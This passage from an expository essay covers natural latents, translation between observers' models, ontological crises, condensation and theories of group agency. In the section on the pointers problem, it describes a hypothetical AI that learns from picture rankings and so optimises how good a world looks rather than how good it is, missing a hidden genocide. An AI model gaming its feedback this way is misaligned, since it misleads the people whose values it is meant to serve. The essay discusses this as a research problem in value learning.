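In an early test, Wentworth simulated a random network of variables with linear relationships and compared distant regions of 110 variables each. The dependence between two regions had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability in one artificial system, but not human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

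Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that useful summaries need not be unique. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes made it up. Wentworth replied that people's needs influence which abstractions they use, so a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones.

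That reply makes the hypothesis compatible with a lot of cultural variation but less useful for goals. Another reader thought that a concept like "tree" probably depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" may depend on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Many of the goals that people ascribe to groups are more like "justice" in this respect.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorems concern a narrower idea. A latent variable is one that an observer adds to a model to explain what she observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ (lambda), the conditions are:

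- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The error is I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ), the information in bits that one part still carries about the other for someone who knows Λ.
- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ after seeing only that part.

Λ is an exact natural latent if all the errors are zero, and an approximate one if they are small. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

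Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if some quantity computed from one part always equals a quantity computed from the other, and the parts are independent once we know that quantity. Two independent dice have only a trivial natural latent, a constant.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. She initially thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each batch gives her information about the other, because both depend on the bias. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The table compares four ways of summarising what they share.

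| Summary | Information one batch still carries about the other | Uncertainty about the summary after seeing only the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| The side that came up more often in the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Every flip of the first batch, in order | 0 | About 720 bits |
| The tenth of the scale that contains the bias | 1 bit | 0.3 bits |
| The exact bias | 0 | Unlimited |

The first summary satisfies redundancy almost perfectly, because the same side comes up more often in both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. But it fails mediation, because the exact count in the first batch still helps predict the second. If Carol knows only that the first batch had more heads than tails, she will expect many more heads in the second after hearing that the first had 900 than after hearing that it had 510.

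The second summary trivially satisfies mediation, because someone who knows every flip of the first batch can learn nothing more about it from the second. It fails the other condition because nobody could reconstruct the order of those flips from the second batch.

The bias is the natural candidate, but only an approximate one. No batch determines all of its decimal places, so we have to round it. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error.

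*Calculating natural latents via resampling* introduced a stronger definition of redundancy than the one in earlier posts. The weaker definition requires that we can recover the summary when any one part is missing, while the stronger one requires that we can recover it from any one part alone. These are equivalent when there are two parts, but not when there are many. If every flip counts as a separate part, 1,999 flips reveal the bias about as well as 2,000, but a single flip reveals very little. Similarly, we can estimate the political mood of a large electorate with any one voter left out, but not from one voter. To satisfy the stronger definition, we would have to treat large groups of voters as the parts, as Carol does with her batches.

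### Translating one observer's summary into another's

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, model the same system with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
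- They assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Each one's latent satisfies mediation, so it explains all the dependence between the two parts.

Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, including observations outside X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. Alice's latent is natural, so one can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and always get the same result. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two results are also independent given Bob's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

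For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob might use X₁ as his latent, which satisfies mediation for the same reason as Carol's complete record of her first batch. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too and therefore satisfies redundancy.

The translation may work in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain plenty of detail that Alice's lacks. Each latent is a function of the other only if both are natural.

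If the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows Bob's latent may still have some uncertainty about Alice's, at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. In the coin example, suppose Alice's latent is which side won the first batch and Bob's is the exact bias. The bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, while the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The bound applies even though Alice's latent fails mediation, because this part of the theorem needs only redundancy for her latent and mediation for Bob's.

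The result is more fragile when observers disagree about the observations themselves. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that Alice's and Bob's natural latents need not contain nearly the same information, even if their probabilities are nearly the same. Mixing a small amount of another distribution into an observer's predictions can break the guarantee. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial remedy. If a latent stays approximately natural when we change the proportions of a mixture, it is also approximately natural in each of the mixture's component distributions. But this adds a condition that observers would have to check, and two real observers never have exactly the same probabilities.

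Wentworth and Lorell also mention that people understand one another, that children learn words from a few examples, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. These observations suggest that concepts converge, but they don't show that the concepts are natural latents. The theorem shows that natural latents translate, and it leaves open how many human concepts are natural latents.

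### What a goal is about

Natural latents can help observers agree on what a group goal is about. Suppose a fishing community works two bays of a lake. Each season, the catch in each bay depends on the lake's stock of fish and on local luck. The stock is either high or low, and the difference is large enough that either bay's catch shows which it is. The stock level is then a natural latent over the two catches.

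The biologist's model contains the ages of the fish, and the bank's contains an index of good and bad years. If both predict the two catches with the same probabilities and explain why they rise and fall together, then each model determines whether the stock is high. "The community wants a high stock" therefore refers to the same thing in both models. Any coarse-graining that keeps the stock as a variable also preserves a utility function that depends only on the stock.

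None of this makes the claim true, because we can know the latent without knowing which of its values a group prefers, or whether the group has any preference at all. Suppose there are ten boats, and an extra day of fishing earns a boat's owner 3 but lowers the value of every boat's later catches, including its own, by 1. Each owner gains 2 by going out, whatever the others do. If they all go out, each earns 3, loses 10 and ends up 7 worse off, and the stock collapses. The biologist and the bank can agree perfectly on what a high stock is while the community destroys the stock. "The community wants a low stock" is also about this natural latent, and it would have predicted the collapse better.

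A group can also pursue something its members don't value. If a licensing board charges 3 for each extra day, an owner who goes out loses 1, so the boats stay in harbour and the stock stays high. If the board also adjusts the charge whenever fish prices or breeding conditions change, the community, including the board, will keep the stock high in a wide range of circumstances. It might pass a test for having that goal, even though the boat owners still care only about their income.

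Another limitation is that naturalness depends on how the members behave. Effective information is calculated by setting all causes equally often, whereas natural latents use the probabilities that observers actually assign. If crews in the two bays start exchanging tips by radio, their catches will be related even for someone who knows the stock, so the stock will no longer satisfy mediation. Two observers who agree about an undisturbed system may also disagree about what would happen if someone intervened. The translation theorem doesn't cover such disagreements, but claims about goals depend on what would happen under an intervention.

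A sound group goal also doesn't have to be about a natural latent. Both members of the couple choosing between opera and football would rather be together. If they choose independently, the only natural latent over their two choices is a constant, and nobody could tell from one person's choice whether they met. If they both follow a public coin toss, they always meet, and the natural latent is the venue, which is the only thing they disagree about.

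### Carrying a goal into a new model

Wentworth proposed the hypothesis while trying to solve a problem about goals. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argued that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world. He imagines an AI that learns what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures don't draw his attention to it, he will rank that world as highly as one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second. An AI that learned only from his rankings would optimise how good a world looked to him. *The pointers problem distilled* adds values that depend on things nobody else can observe, such as another person's experience of happiness.

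An AI that respected his values would have to find the variable in its own model that corresponds to "genocide" in his. The translation theorem guarantees that such a variable is available if the concept is natural over observations that he and the AI predict in the same way. Redundancy fails for pictures, because a hidden genocide leaves no trace in most of them and can't be recovered from those. It might hold for other observations, such as census records and survivors' testimony. If only one person can report an experience, there may be no second part of the observations to recover it from. The theorem is therefore least helpful for values about things that leave little evidence.

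The same difficulty arises when a single agent changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms, its goal is no longer well defined.

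De Blanc's solution is to find a map φ (phi) from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it and applying its old utility function U:

U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

If φ leaves it uncertain which old state corresponds to s, the agent averages over the possibilities. When the new model is finer, φ has the same role as τ. A coarse goal always has a counterpart at the fine level once we have φ, so the hard part is finding φ.

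De Blanc looks for a map φ and a second map in the other direction that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A simple search algorithm adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

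He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as it should.

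The result would have been less clear if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. With the same map, the new second square has a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implies that standing in the middle is half as good. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

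Natural latents offer a better answer for temperature. Suppose the quantum model makes the same predictions as the classical one about measurements in two distant parts of the region, and explains why those measurements agree. Temperature is approximately natural over the measurements, so the quantum model approximately determines it, and the agent can keep its goal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check which concepts are likely to survive future theories.

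The corridor is different because the two models predict different observations. An agent that starts at the left end and takes three steps right expects to see the right end under the old model but not under the new one. People usually change their models because the old predictions were wrong, so the theorem applies only to observations that the old model predicted correctly.

Sometimes people have to decide what a goal meant. One comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says that American law used to give landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aircraft arrived, it was unclear whether owners could forbid flights over their fields, and lawmakers eventually changed the law so that they could not. The new rule took little from owners and made air travel possible. Lawmakers had to consider what ownership was for in order to choose it,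 and they could not have learned that from φ or a natural latent.

### Factored spaces and condensation

Two related theories also deal with variables at several levels. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) puts the fine and coarse variables into a single model, instead of connecting two models with a map. Ordinary causal graphs aren't suited to this. Suppose Y is the average of some fine variables X, and Z is Y plus noise. If you know Y, learning X tells you nothing more about Z. Learning Y also tells you nothing more about Z if you already know X, because X determines Y. No causal graph can represent both facts and also show that Z depends on X and Y.

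A factored space describes every possible state of a system as a combination of independent factors. The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. The definition of a history is more complicated if we already know something about the outcome, because that knowledge can make factors dependent.

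Suppose the members of our couple choose independently, so that each choice is a factor. The history of the first person's choice contains one factor and the history of "together" contains both, so the two variables are not structurally independent. If the second person tosses a fair coin, the first person's choice carries no information about whether they will meet, but only because the coin's two outcomes are equally likely. If the second person instead goes to the opera with probability 1/3, the couple meets with probability 1/3 when the first goes to the opera and 2/3 when the first goes to the football.

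Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it for every choice of probabilities for the factors. The variables can be at any level of description, so one can ask whether a coarse variable depends on a particular fine one. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest their theory could help us understand agents through Dennett's intentional stance, but they don't develop this idea, and their framework contains no policies or utility functions.

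Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, is closer to natural latents. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. Information shared by several answers should have its own notebook, because otherwise a clerk might have to carry it twice. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk carries exactly as much information as the answers contain.

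Eisenstat proved that, for two perfect condensations of the same variables, any latent in one, taken together with all the more widely shared latents above it, determines the matching collection in the other, and vice versa. A further theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information may have ended up in neighbouring latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case in which all the parts share a single latent.

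Condensation can also represent several layers of shared structure. A model of a firm might have one latent for the state of the economy, which affects everybody's work, and another for regional demand, which affects only the sales staff. This would suit a group whose departments have goals of their own.

But a perfect condensation is not always possible, and Demski notes that sometimes even an approximate one isn't. Suppose again that we have the couple, and each person decides where to go by tossing a fair coin. We can ask where the first person went, where the second went, and whether they were together. Each answer contains one bit, and any two are independent, so a shared notebook would have nothing to hold. Yet any two answers determine the third, so all three contain only two bits. With three separate notebooks, a clerk who has to answer every question carries three bits when two would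 be enough. If we remove the "together" notebook, a clerk who has to answer only that question must carry two bits instead of one. Coarse goals often concern variables like "together", which depend on how the members' actions combine and not on anything the members have in common. A factored space can easily represent such a variable.

Demski proposes using condensation to find interpretable features in neural networks, but neither Demski nor the 2026 summary applies it to agents or their goals.

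## Whether a goal ought to survive a change of level

Suppose a company seems to want profit, but we look closer and find only employees with other aims. Some people would conclude that the company never had a goal. Others would say that the answer depends on the level of description, or that the company has a goal of its own. They could all accept the same experiments and proofs and still disagree, because they differ on whether a real goal must appear at both levels, the company and its employees.

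### Goals that disappear on closer inspection

One argument that goals ought to survive a change of level is that a fine description contains everything the coarse one does and more. If a goal appears only when we discard detail, discarding the detail must have created the goal. For example, the car-park barrier seemed to seek profit only because we merged cars with lorries, and the mouse that chose doors at random seemed to avoid the cheese only because we merged three of the doors.

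Few philosophers state this requirement generally, but Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) comes close to stating it for groups. She argues that levels of description are not levels of existence. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas much more briefly than statistical mechanics does, but they follow from the behaviour of its particles. In her view, talk about what a company or a country wants can be a similarly useful shorthand, but only individuals exist and act.

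The comparison with thermodynamics also supports the opposite conclusion. No single molecule has a temperature, but physicists explained temperature without eliminating it when they derived the gas laws from the motion of molecules.

The requirement is also hard to reconcile with people's goals, since a person can want to get home although none of their neurons does. Spiegel answers that we have independent signs that minds exist, but none that group minds do. That may be a good answer to the question of whether companies are conscious, but it doesn't help with a thermostat, or with an actor-critic system, where neither component maximises reward but the pair does.

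Rajcic and Søgaard describe further cases where a goal is hard to find inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance. They conclude that so many different arrangements of weights can serve a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable at this level. Yet anyone could tell the networks apart by testing them on examples from both tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss research on mice, which seem to keep track of their progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself to reach it.

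These cases suggest a weaker requirement. The fine description must explain why the coarse ascription predicts correctly and when it will stop doing so, but it need not contain the goal. The actor-critic pair meets this requirement, because we can prove from a description of its parts that it will respond correctly to changes in its environment. The two-firm market meets it for changes in demand or costs, but not if the firms form a cartel. The barrier fails, because the fine description shows that it would keep turning lorries away after they became profitable.

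### Agency relative to a frame

Someone might reply that there is no fact here to preserve. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any claim about a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that an observer makes beforehand. They start from a widely used definition, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They then argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes.

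The system's boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. One can similarly draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. This choice can change which policy is optimal.

Being the source of an action seems more objective. A bird starts the flapping of its wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't start its own fall. For a more exact test, Abel and colleagues turn to Kenton and colleagues' causal procedure, but its results depend on which variables the model includes, as with the thermometer and its blueprint.

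It is too easy to ascribe goals to systems. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

A fixed policy that prescribes a different action for each situation is adaptive if every change of action counts as adaptation. If only changes of policy count, it isn't adaptive, because it always prescribes the same action in the same situation.

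Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They have not yet defined frames mathematically or found a rule for choosing one, although they mention predictive power as a candidate. "Arbitrary" seems too strong when a practical question determines the choice. Someone asking whether a thermostat will behave differently once a cooler replaces the heater has already drawn a boundary that excludes the thermostat's designers.

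Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from the difficulty of measuring goal-directedness. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first can't tell which without considering what the second expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such calculations soon become intractable. But they grant that a failure to measure something isn't evidence of its absence, and that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful in suitable settings. So the difficulty is a better reason to distrust particular scores than to deny that systems have goals.

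#### Translating between frames

Physicists also use frames, and they still accept that there are facts about motion. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100, her speed is 5 in the train's frame and 105 in the platform's. A simple rule converts one figure into the other, and observers in both frames agree that she is moving 5 kilometres an hour faster than the passengers who stay in their seats. Positions work the same way. *Adlam's Frame* (2026) explains that a particle's position in the frame with A at the origin is just its displacement from A, which physicists can express in any other frame.

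In *The Perspectives of Non-Ideal Quantum Reference Frames* (2025), the defining feature of a frame's perspective is that the dependence on the frame becomes implicit. Claims about goals often leave their frame implicit too. For example, "The thermostat isn't an agent" leaves the system's boundary unstated. If the claim states the boundary, observers who prefer a different one can still check it and agree, as with "The device on the wall, without its designers, would not adapt if a cooler replaced the heater."

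The analogy is limited because the passenger on the train and the person on the platform can each calculate the other's measurements, whereas coarse-graining discards information, so we can usually translate only from a fine description to a coarse one. The commitments about goals and adaptation are also more like standards than viewpoints. Two observers who disagree about which goals are meaningful are like two people who disagree about how tall a tall person must be. Each can apply the other's standard, but only by examining the system again, because one verdict can't be calculated from the other. Even if goals are frame-dependent, there are still plenty of facts to preserve, as long as we specify the map, boundary and standard behind each claim.

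### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit take a third position, that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members but can differ from theirs. Their main example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) is a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
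|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects their conjunction. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, but not liable if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

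A cleverer voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule always gives a group a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything those judgments imply, if the rule meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent members.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike.

The table shows why. The propositions "p", "q" and "not both" each have two supporters, so a rule of this kind must give all three the same verdict. The court can't consistently accept all three. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent, because rejecting "not both" commits the court to "both", and that implies "p", which it has rejected.

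The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. We can add them in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, and the three propositions will still have the same number of supporters. An even number of judges may split equally over p, and the rule would then have to give p and its negation the same verdict.

Groups can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving up one of the conditions. They can let one person decide, or hope that their members' opinions line up along a single scale, in which case the median member's judgments prevail. List and Pettit find it more promising to treat some propositions differently from others, for example by voting on the premises and deriving everything else. A group that wants to act can't accept inconsistent majority judgments. For example, a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in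 June has limited what it can coherently say in September about the rest of the budget.

#### Why the whole set of judgments matters

List and Pettit (2006) conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition generally has to be a function of its members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments on that proposition.

We can see this by comparing the court in the table with a second court that also lets the premises decide. In the second court, one judge accepts both premises, and the other two accept the contract but deny the breach. In each court, one judge considers the defendant liable and two don't. But only the first court finds the defendant liable, because in the second, only one judge accepts the breach. There is a map τ from the judges' opinions to the court's, but we can't build it from a separate map for each proposition.

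A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can bear the loss. Each employee accepts a different pair of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each condition, so if the company votes on the conditions separately, it will buy the guard. Anyone who requires goals to appear at both levels would have to say that the company doesn't want the guard, even though it pays for the guard and can give reasons for doing so.

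### Individualist replies

According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), List and Pettit's argument is invalid. Even if a group's judgment depends on what its members think about other propositions, we may still be able to predict it from facts about the members. For example, anyone who knows all the votes and the rule can work out the court's verdict. The rule matters because two groups whose members have identical opinions can reach different judgments if their procedures differ. But a procedure consists of things that people do, so an individualist can include it in the fine description.

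Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that List and Pettit assume sincere voting. In his example, a committee of three must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, which requires her to be a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. If they vote sincerely on each requirement and the majority results determine the decision, she gets tenure. But the second member opposes tenure and can prevent it by voting that she is a bad researcher.

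| What the members care about | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she gets tenure | Refused | Refused |
| Which reasons the committee accepts | Granted | Granted |

When members vote strategically, the result depends on what they care about and is the same under both procedures. Moen concludes that the members control the group's attitudes, and that we would explain groups better without positing group agents.

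Strategic voting is a serious problem for anyone who predicts a group's judgments from its procedure and its members' sincere opinions. But strategic voters need to know how the others will vote, and to care more about some propositions than others. When they do, adding a variable for what they care about makes the committee's judgments predictable again. Strategic voting may also make those judgments false. If both opponents of tenure vote strategically, the committee will record that the candidate is bad at research and teaching, although a majority believes the opposite in each case.

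Others doubt that the argument applies to many real groups. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that List and Pettit's axioms can naturally be read as descriptions of groups, and dispute their suggestion that irreducible group agents are widespread. Spiegel asks why we should credit a group with a mind of its own when its members' votes conflict, rather than say it has failed to form a view. That would often describe a group of friends better, but it doesn't suit a court, which has to deliver a verdict.

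By contrast, Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, holds that a group is an agent only if it is independent of its members. On this view, couples and reading groups merely share intentions, whereas a corporation sets an agenda that binds its employees whatever they want. Lewis-Martin points out that strikes would never happen if employees always had the same goals as their employer, and that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died.

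On this view, a group whose goals we can reduce to its members' goals is an agent only metaphorically. The view can't be right if it concerns the members' actual attitudes, because a corporation would then stop being an agent whenever its employees came to share its goals. It is more plausible as a claim about what the corporation would do if its employees changed their minds.

### One theory for every level

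A fourth position asks for a single theory of agency at every level but lets the goals differ. Jan Kulveit calls for such a theory in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post that takes the form of a conversation with the AI model Claude. He wants a mathematical account of agents composed of other agents, and has three requirements for it:

- The objects at every level are of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
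- The theory can describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels, or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- The objects represent intentions, including goals and beliefs.

Some existing theories meet the first requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent the same way at both levels, and a log pool of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The second requirement is harder to meet. Kulveit wants to describe goals that one level has about another, such as a corporation's goal of making its employees more loyal. A coarse model that replaces the employees with a single decision maker cannot express this goal, because the employees are no longer in it. A theory that meets the second requirement would probably have to keep both levels in one model, as factored spaces do, and add policies and utilities.

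Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on log pooling, has a similar aim in his post *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025). He compares expected utility maximisation, which treats goals and beliefs as separate, with active inference, which describes everything in terms of beliefs. He hopes to combine them in a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents. He considers a weighted sum of the members' utilities too inflexible and looks for decision procedures that give members no reason to misrepresent what they want.

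Such a procedure would also answer Moen's objection, but Moen argues from results in social choice theory that no collective decision procedure can guarantee truthful voting. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure in the pollution simulation gets honest reports only by using payments.

Even a theory that applies at every level may give different verdicts at different levels. A reader who has doubts about the hierarchical approach illustrates this with a toy model in a review below Kulveit's post. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A player has "intent" if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make her actual choice better than every alternative.

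Suppose both players flip coins. Each might want to match the other's result but believe that the other will somehow foresee and avoid a deliberate choice of heads or tails. A player who believes this expects never to match if she chooses a side, but to match half the time if she flips. Flipping is then her single best option, so she has intent.

If the pair were a single agent who controlled both choices, it would gain nothing by flipping two coins. The flips are worth the average of the four possible results, and at least one of those results is always at least as good as the average.

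This difference between the levels depends on the players' strange beliefs. If each had to believe that the other's choice didn't depend on her own, a coin flip would be worth the average of heads and tails. Neither player would then have intent, and the two levels would agree.

Another reader doubted that a single formalism was the right aim, because people who study economies, nations and minds usually combine several tools and use mathematics only for parts of their subject. Kulveit's model for such a formalism is game theory, which describes patterns common to war and board games but didn't replace the study of either. A theory of hierarchical agency likewise wouldn't have to replace economics or psychology.

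### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on which interventions a claim about a goal has to cover. If a goal must survive every fine-grained intervention, groups have almost no goals and people have few, since damage to a few neurons can change a person's behaviour in ways that nobody would predict by ascribing goals to them.

Spiegel also argues that sanctions only ever reach individuals. She discusses the fine of about five billion dollars that the US consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. An employee who knew nothing of the violations may lose her job because of such a fine.

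In causal abstraction, "fine the company" is a high-level intervention that corresponds to many lower-level ones. The company might cover the fine by laying off engineers, cutting its dividend or paying its managers less. If it would protect people's data better in all these cases, a regulator can treat it as one agent that wants to avoid fines. If the effect depends on who bears the cost, the intervention is ambiguous, just as a diet that raises total cholesterol could raise either LDL or HDL.

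People who agree about the interventions may still disagree about whether successful prediction is enough for a system to have a goal. Dennett thinks it is, whereas Lewis-Martin holds that whether something is an agent doesn't depend on what observers think. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argued that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal that approaches food does so intentionally. For example, an experimenter could make the food retreat whenever the animal approached and see whether the animal learned to back away.

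Part of the disagreement is about interventions, because a theory that predicts ordinary feeding may fail when the set-up is altered. Another part is about whether a goal matters to the system that has it, as Albantakis asked about her simulated creatures. Two observers could disagree about this even if they agreed on every prediction.

Ascribing goals at two levels can also lead us to count the same goal twice. In explanations this is harmless if the coarse goal is only a summary, just as a gas's temperature isn't an extra cause alongside the motion of its molecules. But it matters when we add interests together. Suppose a council is choosing between two plans. The first gives Ana and Ben 2 units of utility each and Carla nothing, and the second gives Carla 5 and the others nothing. The second plan wins by 5 to 4. If Ana and Ben then form a club whose utility is the sum of theirs, and the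 council counts the club as a fourth party, the first plan wins by 8 to 5, although nobody's interests have changed.

The company that bought the safety guard is different, because none of its members shared its goal. Including that goal wouldn't count anyone's interest twice, but we would need a reason to think it matters apart from its effects on people.

Responsibility is harder to divide than interests. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, points out that earlier logics of action took one of two extreme positions. In some, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that includes it, so if a gang commits a robbery, the whole town does too. In others, no larger group ever does, so if two members of a gang commit a robbery, the gang as a whole does not.

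Troquard instead credits a group with an outcome if its subgroups successfully help one another achieve it and every member is involved in this help. On this account, a gang and a smaller group within it can both be responsible for the same robbery without making the rest of the town responsible. A court that fined both groups would still have to check that nobody paid twice.
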